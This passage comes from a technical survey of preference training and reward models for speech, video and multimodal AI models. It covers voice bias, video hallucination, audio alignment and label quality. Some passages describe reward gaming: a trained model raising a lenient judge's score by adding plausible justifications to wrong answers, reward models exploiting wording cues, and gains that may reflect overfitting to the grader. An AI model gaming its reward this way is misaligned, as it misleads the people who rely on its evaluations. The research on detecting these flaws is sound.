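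An overlap score of 1 means that a model gave identical answers to male and female voices. A good model should score close to 1 on questions where the speaker's gender is irrelevant and on stereotyped questions, but much lower on questions where the answer should differ. Six LLaMA-Omni models scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on the irrelevant questions, 0.87 and 0.97 on the stereotyped ones, and 0.83 and 0.94 on those where the answer should differ. Their answers therefore changed little with the voice, even when they should have. On the stereotyped questions, five of the six also significantly favoured the male option for both voices, a bias that can't be detected just by comparing answers between voices.

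It is debatable whether a model should guess a person's sex from their voice, since some voices would mislead it and it could ask instead. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun et al., 2026) proposes a stricter rule: a model may adapt to a speaker's age or gender only if the user asks it to. Under this rule, a model may recommend a men's razor if the user asks for a product that suits their voice, but steering a man towards gadgets without being asked is stereotyping.

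In tests of eight speech models, most could recognize gender but rarely used it well when asked to. Stating the speaker's age or gender in text improved the requested adaptation but also strengthened unrequested stereotypes. The stereotypes persisted when a transcript replaced the speech, which suggests that many came from the backbone. This is compatible with Holtermann and colleagues' results. The backbone may already contain the association, which the model then applies to a speaker based on a voice or a label.

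The rule would change what some developers reward. *ParaS2S* (2025) is a benchmark and training method for fitting answers to how a person speaks, for example by responding differently to surprise and sadness. Ambilduke and colleagues object that it also rewards answers tailored to gender when nobody has asked for this. *ParaBridge* (2026) trains models to respond to emotion and to children's voices, but warns that its model sometimes overreacts to such cues and that others could use the method to profile speakers.

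### Remedies tried so far

No published experiment appears to have used preference training to reduce voice bias. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026) notes that RLHF and similar methods rarely transfer directly to audio models, partly because suitable data are scarce. Preference training for speech has had other goals. For example, *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it to make answers sound natural when spoken aloud.

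The simplest remedy is to change the pitch of the recording. When Holtermann and colleagues lowered the highest voices to the pitch of the lowest, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose female-stereotyped adjectives about equally often for both groups (47.1% and 46.6%). But when Al Ali and colleagues gave all voices the same pitch, three models scored between four and six points lower on MMAU, a general test of audio understanding.

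Al Ali and colleagues instead trained the audio encoder to remove information about the speaker's gender. They attached a small classifier that predicts gender from the encoder's output, and reversed its training signal before it reached the encoder, so the encoder learns to remove the information the classifier uses. A second loss preserves the model's ability to answer questions about audio.

Because some tasks require knowing the speaker's gender, they also trained a third version to imitate the gender-blind model on questions that invite stereotypes and the original model on all other questions. The table shows how often each version identified the speaker's gender correctly, its bias as a log odds ratio, and its MMAU score.

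| Model | Gender detection (%) | Bias | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5 | 0.40 | 42.1 |
| gender-blind | 46.0 | 0.10 | 46.6 |
| combined | 70.4 | 0.23 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9 | 0.24 | 75.0 |
| gender-blind | 54.5 | 0.10 | 71.3 |
| combined | 99.9 | 0.22 | 76.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96.4 | 0.25 | 75.3 |
| gender-blind | 50.8 | 0.18 | 73.5 |
| combined | 93.4 | 0.21 | 73.4 |

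Hiding gender reduced bias in all three models, but not always in the intended way. Qwen3-Omni reached chance level by calling 95.5% of speakers female. Nemotron declined to answer more than a third of the time and was right in 81% of the remaining cases, so its encoder still passed on some information about gender.

The combined version hardly helped the two newer models. More than 80% of their training checkpoints were more biased than the original models, and the table shows only the least biased checkpoints that met the other requirements. Because the researchers selected these checkpoints with the same bias test that they report in the table, a drop from 0.24 to 0.22 may be luck. The researchers blame their training data, which reward short, confident answers and sometimes stereotypes. According to one example answer, the speaker's female gender makes the message seem nurturing and less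 authoritative.

### What preference pairs would have to hold fixed

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues had each model answer the same question spoken in six accents. A preference-based remedy could start with answers like these, using the most helpful of the six as the chosen answer and the least helpful as the rejected one. Training would then use this pair with every voice, so that speakers who had received vague advice would get the better answer and nobody would get a worse one.

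The recordings would need the same words and, as far as possible, the same speed, emotion and sound quality. Each accent would need many voices, including real ones, or the model might learn to respond to individual speakers or to flaws in the voice cloning. The two answers should be similar in length and format, so that the model doesn't just learn to write more. People who don't know which voice received which answer should check the labels, because an AI judge may miss the differences that matter.

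Even with such data, ordinary DPO would not guarantee equal treatment. Let D(a) be the log-probability of the specific answer minus that of the vague one when the model hears recording a. Suppose D is 1 for a British voice and −1 for an Eastern European one before training. Choosing between only these two answers, the model would give the specific one to the British speaker 73% of the time and to the Eastern European speaker 27%. DPO rewards increases in D relative to the reference model, so it might raise both values by 2. The shares would then be 95% and 73%, which is better for both speakers but still unequal.

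An additional term could penalize the remaining difference between two recordings a and a′ of the same words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(a) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(a') + \gamma\,\big(D_\theta(a) - D_\theta(a')\big)^2$$

Here γ sets the weight of the penalty, which is zero only when the model prefers the better answer equally strongly with both voices. The two DPO terms discourage the model from becoming equally unhelpful to everyone. The idea resembles the invariance term in MoD-DPO, but uses a second voice instead of added noise. Nobody has tested it on voice bias.

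The data would also need pairs in which the voice should change the answer. If a user asks for a product that suits their voice, the chosen answer for a man could be the rejected one for a woman. A frightened caller should get a different response from a calm one, and a child may need a simpler explanation than an adult. Without such examples, a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring everything in the speech except the words.

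## Preference training for video, speech and mixed inputs

Developers can apply the DPO loss to video or speech without changing the formula, but what the model learns depends on how the two sides of each preference pair differ. The evidence for an answer about a video may lie in two seconds out of two minutes, or in the order of two events. A single label on a spoken answer covers both its words and its sound. A model that takes several kinds of input needs preference data for each of them, and people agree less about answers about images, video and sound than about answers to text.

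### Why the image recipe misses the order of events

Most methods for images damage the picture with noise or a crop and train the model to prefer the answer it gives with the intact picture. Doing the same to every frame of a video does not change the order of events, so the model can reduce the loss by recognizing objects in single frames, without learning that order.

Video models have trouble with the order of events. In *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rearranged the steps in 562 videos of practical tasks. In one video, the person arranges the wires of a cable before stripping off the insulation, which rarely happens in reality. The model had to choose which of four orders the video showed, and one of the options was the usual order.

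Qwen2-VL-7B chose correctly for 54.9% of the original videos and 24.6% of the rearranged ones, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o fell from 67.1% to 16.8%. It switched to the usual order, which was now wrong, on 82% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The scores on the original videos may depend heavily on general knowledge, since a model can often guess the usual order without watching. Misleading text reduced GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 83.6% to 57.9% when the prompt listed the events in the wrong order.

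Frame sampling can also make a model miss short events. A model that receives eight frames from a 107-second video, the average length in this test, gets one about every 13 seconds. If the chosen answer mentions an event that falls between frames, preference training rewards the model for a statement it could not check.

### Rejected answers and rejected videos

Early work scored answers about a video without showing the judge the video. In LLaVA-Hound (2024), GPT-4V wrote detailed captions, and a language model scored answers by comparing them with the captions. This produced 17,000 preference pairs cheaply, but the judge could not detect errors about anything the captions left out.

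*VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen et al., 2025) uses 3,878 videos that people annotated with the times of events, the key frames and the positions of relevant objects. Each of the resulting 7,200 questions has a correct answer and two kinds of rejected answer. If a video shows a man picking up a cup and then opening a door, one rejected answer might reverse the actions, and the other might describe a dog that never appears. The first kind gets a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, so training focuses on plausible mistakes.

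VistaDPO also contrasts visual inputs at three levels:

- For the whole video, the rejected input is an unrelated video.
- For time, it is a part of the same video in which the event does not happen.
- For space, it is a key frame with the relevant object masked.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{object}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

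where the last term compares the chosen and rejected answers token by token. The terms that contrast two videos or frames leave out the partition function, as mDPO's image term does.

The table shows results for Video-LLaVA-7B on VideoHallucer, in percent. This benchmark pairs a question about something in the video with one about something that is not in it. The last column gives the percentage of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly.

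| Version | Things in the video | Invented things | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| with DPO on LLaVA-Hound's data | 83.4 | 43.0 | 29.5 |
| with DPO on VistaDPO's data | 95.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| with VistaDPO, answer and video terms only | 97.2 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| with full VistaDPO | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 |

Video-LLaVA originally answered "yes" to almost everything. Training it on LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs partly corrected this, but the model then denied more things that were in the video. VistaDPO's new data account for about 20 points of its gain, and its new loss function accounts for 16. Removing only the clip term from the loss lowers the final score by 1.3 points, so explicit training on when events happen contributed little to this result.

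Huang and colleagues also compared ways of making the rejected input. Reversing the whole video, choosing a part without the event and moving the key object each worked best at its own level, while black or random inputs did badly. This ranking fits the earlier evidence on images. The exact figures are less reliable, because the accuracies given for reversed and random videos (67.2% and 54.3%) exactly match the finished model's scores on two different benchmarks.

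### Choosing the change to suit the question

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, start from a method that needs no preference labels. It takes a question x and answer y from ordinary fine-tuning data and changes only the video. With R for the log-ratio to the reference model, v for the original clip and v′ for the altered one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta R(y \mid x,v) - \beta R(y \mid x,v')\big)$$

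This applies mDPO's image term to video, without comparing answers. It works only if the answer is wrong for the altered clip. A reversed video is a good rejected clip for a question about which of two things happened first. But if the question is what colour the box is, the same answer is still correct for the reversed clip, and the loss penalizes the model for giving it. Ding and colleagues call such clips false-rejected.

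One experiment tested whether false rejections do harm by shuffling the frames of two sets of 3,000 examples. Training on the set with questions about time reduced hallucination and preserved general ability. General ability fell and training became unstable on the set with randomly chosen questions.

Sorting the questions by hand or with a language model would be expensive, so PaMi-VDPO makes two altered clips for each question. One has its frames shuffled, and the other comes from elsewhere in the same video or is a small crop. The method measures how much each alteration changes the model's output, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence d, and converts the results into weights:

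$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{e^{d_1} + e^{d_2}}$$

The weighted sum of the two log-ratios then replaces R(y | x, v′) in the loss. Suppose the question is about the order of two events, and d is 0.1 for the crop and 0.6 for the shuffled clip. The crop then gets a weight of 0.38 and the shuffled clip 0.62. The divergence between two distributions cannot exceed 0.69, so the formula as printed gives each clip at least a third of the weight, and a false rejection still has some influence.

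The next table compares methods applied to LLaVA-OneVision-7B with the same set of about 10,000 examples. For the DPO version, GPT-4o labelled answers that the model had generated from altered videos. The last column is the average accuracy on three general video benchmarks.

| Version | Things in the video | Invented things | Both correct | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 84.1 | 60.8 | 48.5 | 67.0 |
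| with supervised fine-tuning | 85.1 | 61.1 | 50.1 | 68.0 |
| with DPO | 81.9 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 67.6 |
| with one altered clip | 75.5 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 65.9 |
| with PaMi-VDPO | 82.8 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 68.2 |

Training with one altered clip made the model better at recognizing that invented things were absent, but much worse at confirming real ones. PaMi-VDPO avoided most of that decline. It beat DPO by 2.6 points on the combined score without paying for labels, although its advantage on LLaVA-Hound's data was only 1.3 points. Weighting the two clips equally improved on the original model by 4.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the full method, so most of the benefit comes from using two different alterations.

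The weights also have a weakness: they depend on the model being trained. If the model ignores the order of events, shuffling the frames barely changes its output, so the shuffled clip gets the smaller weight when the model most needs to learn from it. Liang and colleagues instead build order into the training data with PanoDPO, which adds pairs of contrasting videos and pairs of contrasting questions to the usual pairs of answers. They report that this makes models more robust to rearranged events.

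### One label for words and sound

A model that speaks usually produces text tokens, which carry the wording, and sound tokens, which a decoder turns into audio. Half a minute of speech takes perhaps a hundred text tokens and several hundred to several thousand sound tokens, depending on the encoding. The log-probability of the answer is the sum over both types:

$$\log\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{\text{text}} \log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_{\text{sound}} \log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

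If a judge prefers a spoken answer because its advice is better, ordinary DPO also makes every sound token in that recording more likely, including those for incidental pitch and pacing that the judge did not care about. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured DPO's updates and found that the text tokens received most of the training signal. The updates to the sound tokens were weak and inconsistent, and over many steps they could make the voice less natural.

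A separate label for how a spoken answer sounds would help only if the label were reliable. Chen and colleagues had people and AI judges rate several hundred spoken answers, once for meaning and once for sound. The AI judges agreed with people more closely and more consistently on meaning than on sound.

WavAlign therefore applies preference updates only to text tokens. It uses GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same input. Supervised fine-tuning on example recordings covers all tokens and keeps the voice stable. The two losses share one training step:

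$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.8\;\sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big)\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{4}$$

At each step, the model gives four spoken answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the audio of each from 1 to 5. R_max is the best score, Var(R) is the variance of the scores, and k controls how sharply λ depends on the best score. With k = 1, scores of 2, 2, 5 and 5 give a λ of 0.40, while scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4 give 0.04. The preference loss therefore has more influence when at least one answer is good and the answers differ clearly in quality. Otherwise, the model mostly imitates the examples. Averaging λ over successive steps prevents sudden jumps.

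Chen and colleagues tested two models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio. In the table, "knowledge" is the average score on OpenAudioBench, which tests the text of the answers. "Expression" is the average on VStyle, where Gemini 2.5 Pro rates the speech from 1 to 5 for qualities such as style and empathy.

| Version | VITA-Audio: knowledge | VITA-Audio: expression | Kimi-Audio: knowledge | Kimi-Audio: expression |
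|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0 | 2.55 | 69.1 | 2.56 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 2.59 | 64.9 | 2.71 |
| with DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 | 61.8 | 1.70 |
| with DPO on text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 | not tested | not tested |
| with GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 | 69.2 | 2.65 |
| with GRPO on text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 | not tested | not tested |
| with WavAlign | 57.6 | 2.91 | 70.8 | 2.90 |

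DPO on all tokens damaged both the voice and the content of the answers. Restricting DPO to text tokens prevented most, but not all, of this damage. On AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, VITA-Audio's score fell from 94.1 to 65.0 with DPO on all tokens and to 71.3 on text tokens only. WavAlign raised the score to 97.1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reward during training and also graded expression, so part of the gain in expression may be specific to its scoring. A listening test over 80 pairs of answers supports the result: people preferred WavAlign's version of VITA-Audio in 69% of judgements and the original in 18%. Listeners did not compare it with the versions trained by fine-tuning or GRPO alone. Chen and colleagues caution that a more reliable audio judge could change their conclusions about training on sound tokens.

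### Pairs that differ only in sound

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, do use preferences about sound, but they keep the words fixed. Their model first writes its answer S and then speaks it. For each turn in a set of recorded telephone conversations, they sampled ten spoken versions of the same text and paired a better version y⁺ with a worse one y⁻. With h for the conversation so far, the quantity that DPO increases relative to the reference model is

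$$\Delta = \log\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid h, S) - \log\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid h, S)$$

Because both versions say the same thing, the model cannot lower the loss by changing its advice.

Automatic tools selected the pairs. UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural a recording will sound to listeners, was used for 32,000 pairs. Another 61,000 came from checking how accurately a speech recognizer could transcribe each version, and 21,600 from comparing each version's emotion with that of the speaker in the real conversation. For another 51,100 pairs about meaning, a language model compared written answers, and training on these pairs changed only the probability of the text.

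In the second row of the table, each figure comes from a separate model trained only on pairs of the corresponding type. The emotion rank compares several systems by how closely they match the human speaker. Lower is better for both emotion rank and word error rate.

| Training pairs | Meaning (0–10) | Naturalness (UTMOS) | Word error rate (%) | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1 | 2.29 |
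| One type at a time | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Meaning, naturalness and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0 | not reported |
| All four types | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 3.00 |

Each type of pair improved the quality it targeted, which suggests that DPO can train how speech sounds when the words are identical and the label concerns only the sound. Combining the types worked well except on emotion, where the model did worse than before training even though its data included emotion pairs. Arora and colleagues suspect that the language model used to judge meaning rewarded safe, generic answers, which leave less room for emotion.

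The sound may have improved less than the scores indicate. The study used UTMOS both to select the naturalness pairs and to measure the outcome, and the emotion score relies on the same software as the emotion pairs. The model could have learned to score higher with these tools without sounding better to listeners, and the study had no human listening test to rule this out.

Arora and colleagues also trained a full-duplex model, which listens while it speaks. Such a model produces speech in short blocks and commits to each one before it knows what the user will say next. A label for every block would be hard to define, since half a sentence is neither helpful nor unhelpful, so they keep one label for the whole answer and add up the blocks:

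$$\log\pi_\theta(y \mid h) = \sum_b \log\pi_\theta(y_b \mid h_b)$$

Here y_b is the speech in block b, and h_b contains everything both speakers have said before it. The judge's score for meaning rose only from 5.95 to 6.00, although the answers became more similar to the human speakers' answers. None of the preference pairs concerned when to speak, wait or stop, the decisions that distinguish full-duplex conversation. An earlier method, ORISE, rewards good timing with rules applied to the audio, but does not train the other qualities.

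### How preference data differ between modalities

The largest datasets for images and speech contain more than 100,000 comparisons, but human labels for video are scarce.

| Dataset | Modality | Examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | images | about 120,000 | people |
| VLFeedback | images | 80,000 | GPT-4V |
| LLaVA-Hound | video | 17,000 | AI, from captions |
| VistaDPO-7k | video | 7,200 | people |
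| Arora and colleagues | spoken dialogue | 165,700 | automatic tools |
| Align Anything | text, images, video, audio | 200,000 | people and AI |

OmniDPO used about 9,000 pairs and MoD-DPO about 18,000, both for video with sound, as described earlier. Larger datasets are not always more varied or more effective. The spoken-dialogue set is large, but its answers come from one model and its conversations from one English telephone corpus. VistaDPO's small set draws on 14 video datasets, and plain DPO worked better on it than on LLaVA-Hound's 17,000 pairs.

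*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured label quality across modalities. For each type of task, ten annotators compared 100 pairs of answers. The table shows their percentage agreement, first with simple choices alone and then with written feedback on each answer added.

| Task | Choice only | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a text question | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Answer about an image | 62.5 | 70.5 |
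| Answer about a video | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Answer about audio | 61.8 | 68.6 |
| Generate an image | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Generate a video | 60.8 | 65.8 |
| Generate audio | 58.7 | 64.3 |

Two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% implies that about one label in six is wrong, and agreement of 62% implies that about one in four is. A model therefore learns less from the same number of comparisons for video or audio than for text.

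### Turning critiques into preference pairs

Written feedback can explain why an answer is worse, while a binary label records only which answer was preferred. In Align Anything, this feedback consists of a critique and a suggestion for improvement. A critique could be that a description of a recording is fluent but leaves out the siren in the background.

Ji and colleagues first train a separate feedback model to write such critiques. They then have the model they want to improve answer a question and rewrite its answer using the feedback model's critique. Finally, they train that model with DPO or PPO on pairs in which the rewritten answer is chosen and the original is rejected. Both answers come from the model being trained, so they resemble its current output and tend to differ in the faults that the critique mentions.

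According to AI judges, the rewritten answers beat the originals in 58% of comparisons for images, 64% for video and 65% for audio. These figures fell below 50% when the model criticized its own answers without a trained feedback model. Even with the feedback model, a large minority of the rewrites were not improvements, and any of these used as chosen answers in training add wrong labels.

LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 90.0 on LLaVA-Bench before training, 88.2 after DPO on the human choices and 97.4 after DPO on pairs from critiques. For Qwen2-VL-7B on questions about video, the scores were 3.01, 3.03 and 3.29 out of 5. Audio improved least, with Qwen2-Audio scoring 6.61, 6.64 and 6.71 out of 10. Ji and colleagues report that their method improved scores 5.83 times as much as ordinary RLHF on average, but such ratios are unstable when the baseline gain is small. In the video example, the ratio is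 14 because the critique pairs raised the score by 0.28 and the human choices raised it by only 0.02.

Training on pairs generated from just a quarter of the written feedback gave better results than training on the full set of binary choices. However, written feedback takes longer to produce than a click, so this does not show that it is cheaper.

Each of these experiments used a model for one combination of inputs and outputs, because Ji and colleagues had no suitable open model that handled every modality. They therefore could not test the effect of training a single model on all the modalities together.

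### Training an omni-modal model

Guo, Song and colleagues at Ant Group faced that problem with a model for text, images, video and audio. In *M2-omni* (2025), they describe how answers after instruction tuning were often too short, badly formatted or irrelevant. To fix this without losing other abilities, they added an instruction-tuning loss to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}}$$

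The second term trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers and examples from its earlier instruction data. These examples cover every modality, and there are as many of them as there are preference examples. The encoders stayed frozen, and training updated only about 5% of the backbone's weights. For the preference pairs, M2-omni and GPT-4o each answered prompts from real users, and people picked the better answer, judging by relevance, fluency, content and format.

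On nearly 300 user conversations, GPT-4o's average rating of the 9-billion-parameter version rose from 3.73 to 4.60 out of 5. Most of the gain came from more informative and better formatted answers. The 72-billion-parameter version's rating rose from 4.35 to 4.60. Average scores on a set of image benchmarks fell by 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively, much less than the drop that DPO alone caused in some models.

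The ratings probably overstate the improvement. GPT-4o wrote some of the chosen answers, drafted the reference answers for the test and graded the results, so a model that learned its style would score well. After training, the smaller M2-omni beat GPT-4o on informativeness, which suggests that long, detailed answers score higher on this measure. Guo and colleagues report the effect of this stage only for conversations and image benchmarks, so it is unclear whether it helped or harmed answers about sound.

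The Qwen team post-trains Qwen3-Omni's Thinker, the part of the model that writes the answer, in three stages (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025). The team starts with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, then trains the Thinker to match stronger text models' probabilities for each token. The last stage is reinforcement learning, with rewards much like those for Qwen3-VL. Programs check clear-cut answers, Qwen3 judges other general tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL judges tasks that depend on images.

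Neither Qwen3 nor Qwen2.5-VL can process sound. They can judge the content of an answer about a recording if they have a transcript or a reference answer, but they cannot check from the audio whether the speaker sounded frightened. The design avoids part of the problem that WavAlign addresses, because a reward for the Thinker's text does not act directly on the sound tokens, which the separate Talker produces. The reward can still affect the voice indirectly, through the internal representations that the Talker receives.

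The successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, keeps this division. Its developers first use distillation to bring answers to spoken input up to the quality of answers to text, then apply reinforcement learning to improve interaction with users. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* also describes a Talker that adjusts loudness, rhythm and emotion to the conversation. To train such behaviour with preferences, developers need a judge that can assess from the audio whether the tone suits the words.

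## Reward models that judge answers across modalities

Training can only improve what the reward model detects. Qwen3-Omni's judges could not process sound, but many judges that do receive the image or recording still rely largely on the wording of the answers.

### Scores and written judgements

A score-output reward model, also called discriminative, is a multimodal LLM whose final layer outputs a number, like the reward model for LLaVA-RLHF. A generative reward model outputs text instead. It receives two answers, usually reasons about them, and then names the better one. Developers can train it by imitation, or by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when it names the answer labeled as chosen.

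Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained score-output and generative reward models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 pairs. They tested both types on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, which measure how often a model picks the answer that people preferred; guessing gives 50%. The score-output model averaged 75.6% on VL-RewardBench and 64.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, while a generative model with long written reasoning and reinforcement learning averaged 71.4% and 82.2%. Most of the generative model's lead on Multimodal RewardBench came from safety (99.6% against 42.9%) and coding (79.6% against 49.3%). The researchers suspect that a score-output model would catch up with more training data on those subjects.

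Score-output models take much less compute to run. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes one that rates up to four answers in a single pass but gives no reasons for its ratings. It is still weak on video, where it picked the best of four answers 50.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Researchers first test a reward model by checking how well its judgments agree with labels. They also use it to choose the best of several answers from another model, or as the reward in training, where its mistakes are most harmful.

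### Judging familiar data without the image

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained score-output models based on InternVL2-8B, each on one of three datasets: VLFeedback, with ratings from GPT-4V; POVID, with errors inserted into existing answers; and RLHF-V, with human corrections. They then tested every model on held-out pairs from all three datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

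| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on other datasets. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID but slightly below chance on RLHF-V. Dataset size explains little of this gap. Cutting the VLFeedback training set from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered average accuracy on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

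Next, Li, Wen and colleagues removed the images, from training, from testing, or from both.

| Images in training | Images in test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

On familiar data, removing the images lowered scores by one to three points on average. A model that never sees a picture can therefore predict nearly all the labels, including those in POVID, whose rejected answers are wrong because they contradict a picture. The text-only models did badly on new datasets, so they had learned patterns specific to one dataset rather than what makes an answer good. DPO has a corresponding problem, called unconditional preference.

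The models trained with images had learned many of the same habits. To measure this, the researchers split each new test set into pairs that a text-only copy judged correctly and pairs that it got wrong. Averaged over the six combinations of training and test data, the model trained with images was 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. Some gap would appear between any two models, because some pairs are hard for both, but general difficulty probably doesn't explain all of a gap this large.

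### How wording gives the label away

Answer length alone predicts many labels, without the image or the question. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs but in only 31.5% of POVID's.

Other cues are subtler. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the test sets, the accuracy of the text-only models fell only slightly. In POVID, the inserted errors often add details that nobody asked about. Suppose a photograph shows a red mug, and the question is what colour it is. The chosen answer is "The mug is red", and the rejected one is "The mug is blue and stands beside a pair of glasses". A reward model can get this pair right by penalizing the unrequested mention of glasses.

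If the correct answer is instead "The mug is red and stands on a desk" and the wrong one is "The mug is blue", the same habit favours the wrong answer. When the researchers made a similar change to one of POVID's pairs, both the text-only model and the model that could see the image failed to prefer the correct answer.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Removing every such cue by hand is impractical, since people may not notice them. Li, Wen and colleagues instead train two reward models side by side, one with images and one without, and use the text-only model to find the pairs that wording cannot settle. If L is the Bradley-Terry loss of the model with images on a pair, and L_text is the loss of the text-only model on the same pair, the pair's weight and the new loss are

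$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = w\,\mathcal{L}$$

Suppose the model with images gives the chosen answer a 60% probability of being better, so L is 0.51. If the text-only model gives that answer 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the pair gets a weight of 0.09. If the text-only model gives it only 20%, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.76. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text-only model misjudges. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so the method adds no computation when the reward model is in use.

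Reweighting raised average accuracy on new data from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on new data. The reweighted models also picked better answers from 64 candidates. With RLHF-V as training data, the standard model's choices scored 39.9 on MM-Vet, below the 43.4 that InternVL2-8B scored without selection, while the reweighted model's choices scored 44.5. Reweighting helped in all nine combinations of three training sets and three benchmarks, though some gains were small.

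The text-only model also fails on mislabelled pairs, so the method may give them more weight than easy, correctly labelled ones.

### Prompted judges and the image

Developers often use a general model as a judge without training it for the task. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that such judges also gain little from the image. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. No model they tested this way gained five points or more on either of two benchmarks.

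Wording alone may settle many pairs, so a small gain does not prove that a judge ignores the image. The errors are better evidence. GPT-4o chose the answer that people preferred 85.3% of the time when it was the more informative of the two, but only 26.3% of the time when it was the less informative. This 59-point gap shrank to 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long, so length explains only part of it. GPT-4o also judged which answers were more informative, which may exaggerate its own gap, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was still 40.6 points.

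The proposed remedy is to have the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into a reference, and then compare the originals with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8%. On the pairs where the less informative answer was better, it rose to 45.3%, a large improvement but still below chance. Judging this way takes about twice as long.

Newer models differ widely in how much their scores depend on the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models score answers with the real image and again with a black one. A careful judge should give a lower score with the black image because it can no longer verify the answer. On a scale from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (a drop to the minimum score), Gemini 3 Pro's reduction was 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5's 0.68, GPT-5.1's 0.19 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 0.08. The weakness is therefore not inherent in using a multimodal LLM as a judge.

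Written reasoning can also mislead a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers one at a time, with and without a short justification. The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without a justification and 29.7% with one. They also rejected fewer correct answers when a justification was included, so the justifications mainly made them more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of two exceptions. Using a lenient judge as a reward model is risky because the model being trained can raise its score by adding a plausible justification to a wrong answer.

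### What preferences about text can teach

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared more than ten preference datasets, including text-only data, by training the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B reward model on one dataset at a time. Four of their results, in percent, show where text-only data work.

| Training data | Type | Pairs | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | images | 83,000 | 65.3 | 92.4 |
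| MMPR | images | 2 million | 69.8 | 95.5 |
| Tulu-3 | text | 65,000 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| Olmo-2 | text | 378,000 | 71.4 | 57.6 |

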